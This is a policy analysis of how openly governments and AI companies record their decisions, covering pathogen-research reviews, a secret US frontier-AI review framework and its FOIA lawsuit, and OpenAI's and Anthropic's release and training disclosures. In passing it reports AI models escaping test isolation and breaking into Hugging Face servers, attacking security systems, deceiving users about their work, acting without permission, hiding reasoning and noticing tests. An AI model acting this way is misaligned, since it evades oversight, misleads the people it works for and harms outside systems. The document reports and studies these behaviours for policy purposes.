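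CDC's caution is reasonable, but it applies mainly to details about particular projects. In GAO's account of its interviews, no official argues that publishing the totals would be dangerous. This suggests that the agencies kept at least the totals private out of habit or because no one had told them to publish, and that a clear requirement would be enough to change that.

GAO recommended to HHS that the public receive, "as appropriate" and with regular updates, the outcomes of the reviews, the steps that agencies and researchers took to reduce risk, and the total number of higher-risk projects. The recommendation covers research in government laboratories and research that the government pays others to do.

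HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendation. It pointed out that dangerous gain-of-function research was suspended and promised that, once the new policy was in place, it would ensure public transparency about the scope of the research and the measures to reduce its risks. The government issued that policy six months after GAO finished its report. The policy doesn't fully keep the promise, because the body's annual report need not describe safety measures and covers only proposals the body has reviewed. HHS could choose to publish the rest. GAO lists the recommendation as open.

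The department had received similar advice before. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), GAO recommended that HHS tell the public more about its reviews of enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, including who takes part, what expertise they have and how they apply the criteria. GAO also asked HHS to develop standard terms so that officials would consistently identify which proposals need a review. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed then either, and by December 2025 it had not carried out the recommendations.

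That record is unusual. Over the past decade, GAO made 58 recommendations about the safety and security of pathogen research to HHS and other departments, which had implemented all but nine by December 2025. The recommendation that HHS explain how it reviews the riskiest experiments is one of the nine.

### Minutes from local biosafety committees

NIH's rule on posting minutes covers many more decisions. Institutions that receive NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must post the minutes of local committee meetings held on or after 1 June 2025 as soon as the committee has approved them. GAO reports that NIH regards the minutes as a record of the committee's reasoning, including its assessments of risk.

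UTHealth Houston's *IBC Minutes* (2025) shows how this works at a large medical university. The committee approved the minutes of its 11 September meeting on 9 October, so the public had to wait at least four weeks to read about September's decisions. The chair reminded members not to discuss any protocol with anyone outside the committee, so they can hardly explain a decision publicly, even when the minutes are on the university's website. The committee also approved a message to researchers about NIH flagging potentially dangerous gain-of-function work, but the one-line entry doesn't indicate whether NIH had flagged any project in Houston.

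Examples like this one, or the minutes from Nova Southeastern University, show that some institutions comply, but not how many don't. NIH has made that easier to find out by posting the membership lists of all active committees registered with it. Anyone could now use those lists to check each institution's website for minutes, though it would take a while.

NIH has also proposed to extend what institutions must post. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments until 19 October on a draft biosafety policy that would replace the current guidelines. Those guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The new policy would also cover natural pathogens that cause disease in people, along with hazards such as toxins (NIH, 2026), so a committee's work on an unmodified but dangerous virus would come under the same rules as its work on an engineered one.

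Every institution would have to use NIH's template for its minutes. At present, one committee may record a few sentences about risk while another records only a vote, and a reader can't tell whether the second committee had any discussion. A template would let people compare institutions, provided that it requires reasons and committees write real ones.

Institutions would also have to post reports of accidents and other incidents on public websites, including minor ones that they don't have to send to NIH. Currently, anyone who wants those reports has to make a FOIA request. People could use the reports to check approval decisions. For example, if a committee had judged a laboratory's precautions adequate and three workers later needed treatment, the neighbours could read both the committee's decision and the accident report.

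Two of the proposed changes might reduce what the public can see. The draft would let one or a few committee members approve certain classes of lower-risk research on the committee's behalf, which current rules forbid. An approval by one person may leave less of a record than a vote at a meeting. Institutions would also stop sending annual membership lists to NIH and keep them on their own websites instead, which could make it harder for NIH to maintain the central list.

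The July policy also requires universities that propose potentially dangerous gain-of-function research to set up a separate "institutional review entity" of at least five experts. This group analyses the project's risks and benefits with the scientist and later checks that the safety plan is working. The government encourages universities to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee, but it also suggests non-disclosure agreements to protect sensitive information. The policy doesn't require the group to post minutes. A university might therefore have to publish its discussion of a routine experiment with a modified mouse cell, while the group reviewing its most dangerous project could work entirely in private.

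The danger of misuse that Moritz described may justify keeping the analysis secret, but the group could still publish the date of its meeting, the members present and the result of any vote.

### Project registers in Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia both have public registers of individual projects, which disclose more than an annual total but less than a full set of minutes. Under Britain's Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, keeps a register of the work that laboratories have notified to it. Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000 requires the gene technology regulator to keep a public record that includes the licences it has issued and their conditions.

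The Australian record is closer to a register of approval decisions, because a licence is the regulator's permission to go ahead. The British one is based on what the laboratory has told the regulator. Both keep some commercial information confidential, and neither is specific to pandemic risk, because the underlying laws cover many kinds of genetically modified organism. But both let the public find out about a particular project, and the new U.S. review body will not have to make that possible.

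## Why are the US government's reviews of frontier AI models secret?

The US government keeps its rules for reviewing frontier AI models secret, but the public usually learns which models officials have held back, because customers notice when a product disappears or arrives late. It did almost the opposite with its pathogen reviews, publishing the criteria in 2017 and then disclosing little about how it applied them. The White House finished a written framework for its AI reviews at the end of July 2026 and showed it to selected companies. It has since refused to release any of the seven-page document, mainly on national security grounds.

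### The order behind the reviews

In May 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, made agreements with AI developers to test their models. Meanwhile, the White House was drafting an order that would give a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks. President Trump declined to sign the draft on 21 May because he disliked the text and did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Trump signed a version on 2 June that gave it 30 days.

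Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", organisations that get to use it early. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that critical infrastructure operators can strengthen their defences before everyone has the model.

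The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they can have it before the public does. The order doesn't mention approving or rejecting models, and it expressly says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, so officially there may be no approval decision to publish. Nondisclosure terms protect whatever a developer shows the government, and the order doesn't require the government to tell the public anything.

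### What American and British testers publish

A week after the order, Miller (2026) reported in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* that Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, citing national security. Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, runs the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. The report appeared on an investment website, and the instruction does not seem to be public, so its exact terms are uncertain.

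If the report is right, the government stopped publishing evaluations that had given outsiders some evidence about the models. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and its British government counterpart, UK AISI, published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release. These joint reports named the models, described the tasks and compared the results with those of earlier models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

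Under the new order, agencies share their classified assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". In a June letter about CAISI, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) noted that the NSA's director makes this decision. The letter also described a healthy and competitive American field of AI researchers and benchmarking organisations. They can publish their own results, but they can't reproduce government tests they aren't allowed to see.

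UK AISI has continued to publish results for named models. In early 2024 it said it would release selected findings, leave out proprietary and security-sensitive material, and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. A government can evidently protect its tests and still tell the public roughly how a model performed.

UK AISI is a limited comparison because it is not a regulator and does not decide whether a model may be released. It publishes evidence, which is only one part of a decision record. Openness is probably easier for it as a result. If an American agency published an alarming score for a model, people would ask why officials had allowed its release.

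### What came out about Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to intervene against two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls restrict sending sensitive technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners in the US. The new review did not exist yet.

According to a letter from senators published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), the department told Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose what it was. It was later described as a narrow "jailbreak" finding, meaning that someone had found a way to make a model ignore its safeguards.

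The department and Anthropic then negotiated in private. On 26 June some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. The senators count eighteen days of controls. Accounts that give nineteen presumably include both the first and last days.

OpenAI also limited access to its newest model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, after discussions with the government but this time without an order. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) describes an informal negotiation that restricted the model to partners the government had vetted. Officials reportedly cleared a wider release on 8 July. *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026), from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, summarises a TechCrunch article published the next day on how little anyone could see of the government's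 process for approving models such as GPT-5.6 and Fable. A CSET analyst had commented for the article.

| Decision | What became public | Through whom | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | The outcome, the type of legal power and later a brief reason | Senators and a company's lawsuit | The evidence, and why a narrow finding justified the suspension |
| Restore Mythos 5 to some users, 26 June | The outcome | Senators | The partners and how officials chose them |
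| Lift the controls, 30 June | The outcome | Anthropic | The reasons and anything Anthropic agreed to in return |
| Limit GPT-5.6, 26 June | The outcome and the government's part in it | OpenAI and senators | The reasons and the partners |
| Clear GPT-5.6, reported 8 July | The outcome | The press | The tests, the criteria and the reasons |

The government gave a public reason for only the first of these decisions, and that reason was too short for an outsider to judge. The lawsuit in the table is Legion LegalTech's, filed against the United States on 23 June. Protect Democracy, citing the company's complaint, reports that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply.

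All five decisions also came before the framework was finished. Officials must have used other rules or none, so even publishing the framework would not fully explain the decisions.

### A framework for selected readers

The White House met its own deadline for the AI framework, which CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported complete on 3 August. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. An unnamed official acknowledged to reporters that the text was not classified, but added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", a remark that Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes from Axios.

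By then, the White House had previewed the text with a select group of technology companies, Semafor reported. Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, were largely left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, though they did not ask for the outcome of any particular review. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, led the effort with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories argued that Congress needs the full text to write rules for frontier AI into law (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

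CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the framework's text was still unpublished. A month later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic facts that outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to UK AISI because it can't test a model before release unless the developer provides access. If the framework restricts that access, the British government could have less to publish.

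### The lawsuit over seven pages

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested records under FOIA from Cairncross's office, the president's science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department bureau that had issued the June directive. It asked for the framework's full text, records showing which companies were taking part or had been considered, and the legal authority behind the scheme.

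It also wanted the terms, participants and legal basis of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that companies and agencies use to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities. The White House had launched GOLD EAGLE in July under the same order, but the press release announcing it did not name any participants.

Protect Democracy asked the agencies to expedite its request, and they had ten days under FOIA to decide whether to do that. On the tenth day, Cairncross's office said it would need more than twenty days because it had limited resources to search for and review the records, according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). The nonprofit sued all four agencies on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have forced them to act before the case was decided.

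Its main argument for speed was that the information would go out of date within weeks. Developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, and officials can apply the secret rules to each one. Congress also had to decide by 30 September whether to renew the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE depends on, and members would be voting without having seen the programme's terms.

In a joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the records on legal authority. On 30 October, Cairncross's office answered for all four agencies and withheld everything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office withheld the records despite the September agreement. But narrowing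 a request mainly settles which records an agency has to look for, and the agency can still claim that the law exempts them from disclosure.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an account of the letter on a site that follows AI lawsuits, gives the details. The government found 30 records with 60 pages in total and claimed that it could not release even part of any of them. It attached a Vaughn index, a list named after a 1973 court case, in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives the legal ground. The records were:

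- the framework itself, which is seven pages long and carries the date 31 July (Exemptions 1, 3 and 5)
- an unfinished executive order about AI security from 24 May, also seven pages (Exemption 5)
- 28 messages that officials sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners who could use a model before its release (Exemptions 1, 3 and 4).

Exemption 1 covers only information that the government has properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This seems inconsistent with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the text later. The public needs to know which of these happened, because a court might look more closely at the reason for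 classifying the text if the government did so after the request. Under the classification rules in force since 2009, an agency can classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes part in the decision.

The claim is also surprising for the messages to AI companies. The government can share classified information with company staff who have security clearances, but it normally does so through secure channels. Bot Mutiny describes one of these messages as a letter from the Commerce Department and the rest as emails.

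Exemption 3 applies when another law already keeps the information secret. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to report cyber threats and protects from disclosure the threat information and defensive measures they share with the government. The law could plausibly cover some of what a developer reveals about a model, but it is less obvious how it could cover an entire set of rules that officials wrote themselves.

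Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and the government argues that the partners' names come from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legal advice.

The index discloses a little despite the refusal. Officials were clearing trusted partners by 25 June, more than a month before the framework's date, and were still doing so in mid-September. The government also cites the May draft as its record on the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. If its search was thorough, the agencies had no later memo explaining their legal basis. That would matter if the scheme was compulsory in practice, but it may not if the scheme was truly voluntary, since officials generally need no special law to ask a company to cooperate. The index doesn't list any terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, so either the agencies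 never gave companies written terms or the search missed them.

No court appears to have ruled on these claims by early December 2026. A judge can read the withheld pages in private and order the government to release any part that the exemptions don't cover. Judges tend to defer to the government on classified information, so Protect Democracy may have a better chance if it asks for parts of the framework rather than all of it. The 30-day period, the scheme's voluntary status and the idea of trusted partners are already public in the order, so at least the sentences in the framework that repeat them, if there are any, should be safe to release.

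### How good are the reasons for secrecy?

National security is a strong reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. A foreign government could learn from detailed scores which American model was most worth stealing. Protect Democracy doesn't dispute this and has not asked for the classified tests or thresholds. It wants the procedure, the terms and the criteria for giving or refusing access.

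The government also has a reason to keep the partners' names secret. If a hospital or power company had early access to a model that is good at hacking, criminals might try to reach the model through that hospital or company. But the government could explain how it chooses partners without naming them.

Defenders can also argue that developers, who share unreleased products voluntarily, might stop if the details became public. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP. The risk of losing their cooperation is a good reason to protect what each company submits, but a weaker reason to hide the general terms, which presumably apply to every developer and which several companies have already read.

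Methods for testing frontier models are also still immature. If officials published a threshold now, they might have to change it within months, and companies could treat an early test result as proof that a model is safe. American and British testers dealt with the same problem in 2024 by publishing their findings and calling them preliminary.

Critics worry most that secrecy could let officials favour some companies and punish others. Without published criteria, nobody can tell whether officials treat similar companies alike. In its FOIA request, Protect Democracy cites a Wall Street Journal report that Trump takes a close interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. It worries that these donations could affect which AI companies get favourable treatment. Allen (2026) says in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration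 has retaliated against AI companies that refused to allow some uses of their technology. Neither document contains evidence that money or revenge influenced a decision about a particular model. But if the administration has decided every case fairly, published criteria would make that much easier to show.

Protect Democracy also contrasts the government with OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two outside groups had released their own analysis. Independent testers can use those reports to look for the same failure in other models, but they can't find out whether the government's review tests for it. The comparison is a little unfair, because explaining a past accident is easier than disclosing tests that are still in use.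 But the government could tell testers which kinds of failure it checks for without revealing the test questions.

A developer also has little chance to contest a delay. The June directive was a formal order, and Legion LegalTech described it in a lawsuit within eleven days. But OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6 came out of a conversation, so it would be hard to challenge in court. A company that expects to need approval for its next model also has little reason to try.

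This is why critics call the scheme licensing, although the order rules licensing out. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, asked as early as July whether it was truly voluntary, and Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system. A developer may legally refuse a review, but it would know that the Commerce Department had used a separate power, which the order left untouched, to take two models away from Anthropic's customers within hours. Whether companies feel free to refuse probably depends on what the framework says about those that do, which only its selected readers know.

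### Congress and the missing text

Some members of Congress want to make the reviews openly compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model.

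The bill would give the government much more power than the June order does, but it would also give developers more certainty. The Commerce Department would have to write regulations, which are public, and a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The public would gain less, since people might be able to read the rules without learning how the NSA had applied them to a particular model. MeriTalk mentions no duty to publish the agency's recommendations or its reasons. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Without these, they also couldn't easily check its work.

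The administration has continued to discuss the reviews in private. At a White House meeting of the president's AI task force on 12 November, Cairncross and other officials discussed testing models before release, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an article in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News that relays a Bloomberg report. The official who described the meeting asked not to be named because it was closed to the public.

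*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, and that their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. FOIA's exemptions do not entitle agencies to withhold records from Congress, so from January a committee could demand the framework without waiting for a judge. The White House might resist on other grounds, however, and a committee that received a classified text could not simply publish it.

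## What do AI companies publish about their own decisions to train and release models?

AI companies publish far more about their approval decisions than the federal review does about its own, but mostly when they launch a model. They usually publish a system card at launch, but they seldom disclose who made the decision, whether anyone objected or which alternatives they considered. When a company approves a training run, keeps a model for its own staff or decides against a release, there is no launch, so the public may have to rely on a blog post or a newspaper interview.

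### Who makes the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit assessment of AI companies' safety practices, recommends removing the leaders' power to override the group. As long as they have that power, the group's advice is an important part of the decision record, because someone who sees only the final approval can't tell whether the leaders followed the advice or rejected it.

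OpenAI's advisory group may not review some decisions. In November, OpenAI described three stages for a model: research in sealed-off computer environments, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. But OpenAI wrote only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board's safety committee. It did not specify which ones.

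OpenAI has also broken up the team that studied the worst dangers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The article says this could help, because a central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. But if several teams share the work, outsiders will find it harder to know whose judgement a safety report reflects.

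At Google DeepMind, senior committees have to approve the company's response plan when a model reaches an "alert threshold", a level of capability that calls for extra precautions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes the rule, which lists two councils at Google DeepMind and one at Google as examples of bodies that might approve the plan. The rule joins them with "and/or", so a plan could need approval from only one council or from all three.

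The same comparison describes how, under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would escalate high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

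The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore the commitment. This also matters for disclosure, because with a firm promise to pause, outsiders can check whether a model has met the condition and, if it has, whether the company stopped. If the decision to pause also depends on how far ahead of its rivals the company believes it is, outsiders need to see its reasoning.

### What OpenAI promises to publish

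OpenAI has two overlapping safety frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's own rules for severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI complies with Californian and European law, and contains most of the company's specific promises about documents.

| Part of the record | What OpenAI commits to |
|---|---|
| Changes to the Frontier Governance Framework | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
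| Results of a model's risk assessment | Publish details in a system card or other report at launch |
| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | Write a justification, with no separate promise to publish it |
| Risks of a model that only employees use | Assess them in some cases, with no launch to trigger publication |

The justification in the third row would probably be the most useful to an outsider. It has to explain why the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which they might not be, so an outsider who had it could notice when one of those conditions arose. OpenAI may include much of this reasoning in a system card, but it promises only "details" of its assessments, so it can decide how much to include.

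OpenAI also commits to considering every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The second exception is sensible if the new model arrives on time. But OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. If a company skips an update and then cancels the new model, people will keep using the old model with an out-of-date report.

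Companies still have to use judgement when they apply their rules. OpenAI says that whether a model has reached a risk threshold is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. The Future of Life Institute considers Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed, but asks the company to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Judgement may be unavoidable while the tests are this immature. But if a rule leaves a lot to judgement, people learn less from its publication about how a company will decide, and the reasons for each decision become more important.

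Anthropic's February revision relies on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models, and on roadmaps for improving its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute also praises Anthropic for publishing the specifications for its models' behaviour and the standing instructions they receive. The specifications and instructions show how Anthropic wants a model to behave, but they don't explain why the company thought it safe to release.

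### What OpenAI published about Astra

OpenAI's September post on Astra is a good example of how much a company will disclose voluntarily. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level and that the safeguards were good enough to release it anyway. The evidence for the first judgement is much easier to assess than the evidence for the second.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and built an attack that could take over a computer when the browser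 opened a particular file. OpenAI has published its definition of Critical, so a security specialist could compare these results with it.

The second judgement depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of their requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also has other protections, such as automated classifiers and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. Readers can't check whether all this is sufficient, because the post doesn't include an estimate of how many harmful requests would get past all the protections, or the number that OpenAI would have considered too high.

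OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without being asked. It gave the models the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI later qualified that result. According to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on 9 September, six days after the release, the company added an explanation of how the test related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also warned that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should take into account signs that the model knew it was being tested. These caveats were important for anyone judging the approval. OpenAI deserves some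 credit for recording the change in a dated log, since it could have changed the text without telling anyone.

In the post, OpenAI writes "we believe" when it gives its conclusions. It also never mentions the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, so readers can't tell whether the group recommended the release, whether the leaders followed its advice, or who signed the decision.

OpenAI's post also leaves out the options the company rejected. OpenAI might have considered waiting another month, or releasing Astra only to organisations it had vetted. It could also have decided, for good reasons, against a safeguard even more expensive than its new monitoring, which Constantin reported in August had added about 20% to the company's computing needs.

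The company promised to be open about the remaining risks, but the post's discussion of drawbacks is mostly about inconvenience, such as the chance that a safeguard will interrupt legitimate work. That would matter to people deciding whether to rely on Astra, but those who might suffer from an attack would want to know which failure the reviewers thought most likely.

The people who write these reports may also have too little time. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has resigned, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. In an Atlantic essay in October, he argued that the company's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that new rules alone won't solve the problem. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

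### Disagreement inside the company

OpenAI's published account of the Astra decision contains no dissent, although its employees evidently disagree about safety. In the autumn, 394 of them signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had questioned whether the companies could safely release their most advanced internal models. Neither the petition nor the report proves that anyone opposed releasing Astra.

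OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October, which raised doubts about how freely its staff could object. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

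According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI rejected this account. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising concerns. It added that its staff debate safety and research every day.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these two statements. But they could learn more about internal debate if the company reported how many reviewers opposed a release and why, without naming them.

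### Decisions about training

Training decisions usually become public when a company stops or delays something. Axios revealed on 7 August that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards during training: the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI had stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, and it held back larger runs for longer.

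When OpenAI restarted its large training run at the end of August, it described the new security requirements only in general terms, such as stronger isolation and more monitoring. Its post on Astra includes no separate risk analysis for the run, though the company had considered the run risky enough to delay.

Another halt followed in September, after a model in training used a gap in the network settings to get around its isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November post. The length of the pause is useful to know, but readers would also need to know what had changed by the eleventh day to make it safe to continue.

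Anthropic has disclosed less about its decision to delay the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic said it had made the decision independently of any security incidents, which doesn't explain why it chose to delay.

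Almost all of these examples involve a company being cautious, which reflects well on it. The companies do not appear to list publicly the training runs they approved without delay. Outsiders can study the cases where a company stopped, but they can't work out how often it considered stopping and went ahead.

### Models that only employees use

A model can cause harm before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Employees may also be using models much more capable than the ones the public knows about. Business Standard relays anonymous claims, made to Axios, that some advanced internal models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning. A published record of the decision to let staff use such a model would help people assess these claims.

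In a post on AI policy, OpenAI describes a mandatory test of a model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend, before employees can use the model more widely. The company introduced this step for Astra. But its Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only in some cases, and only for risks that come from a model getting around human oversight. That part of the framework would not cover the risk of an employee misusing an obedient model.

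OpenAI has published some evidence about one internal model that took actions employees did not want while they were using it for long tasks. Before redeploying the model, the company built a new monitoring system and replayed some of those situations. It reported that the system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the actions the system missed to be of low severity and gave examples.

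The example shows that a company can explain an internal decision without waiting for a launch or giving outsiders access to the model. Readers can't tell from it how often companies do this, because OpenAI chose which case to write about and outsiders have no list of the other internal deployments.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra became public on 28 September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave the newspaper an interview, so the report was not simply a leak. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the main parts of the story.

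Jain said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, and was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when that might be unsafe. These reasons are informative, and they are more than the government gave for most of its decisions on models that summer. But Jain's quoted comments include no test scores, so readers can't tell how large the decline was or what result would have been acceptable.

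It is also unclear whether this was a safety decision or an ordinary business one. The Journal reported that OpenAI scrapped the release over its researchers' safety concerns. On television, Altman described it as a normal business decision, saying the model would not have been good for users. In November, OpenAI again gave safety as the reason. The company also hoped to train the same underlying model further for future versions.

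These accounts can all be true, since a model that deceives its users is both unsafe and a bad product, and a company can cancel one version while it works on the next. But they would lead outsiders to different conclusions about OpenAI's safety rules. If the rules required OpenAI to cancel the model, they had a visible effect, but if OpenAI cancelled it because it was an unattractive product, the company might release an equally unsafe model that is more useful.

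It's unclear from the published rules which one the model failed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three main categories of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Deceiving users about completed work doesn't fit neatly into any of them. Acting without permission might count as a cybersecurity risk, because OpenAI treated a model's unauthorised actions as one of two ways that Astra could cause serious harm. The company was also rewriting the framework at the time. A short statement from OpenAI would have answered the question, and it's hard to see how naming the rule could help an attacker.

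### Would safety cases for training be public?

On the day the Journal published its story, OpenAI proposed a new kind of document that could fill many of these gaps. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star" because nobody yet knows how to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

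Engineers in other dangerous industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case can also inform decisions about internal use. A good safety case has to connect the evidence to the conclusion, so it would contain most of what an outsider can't find in OpenAI's post on Astra.

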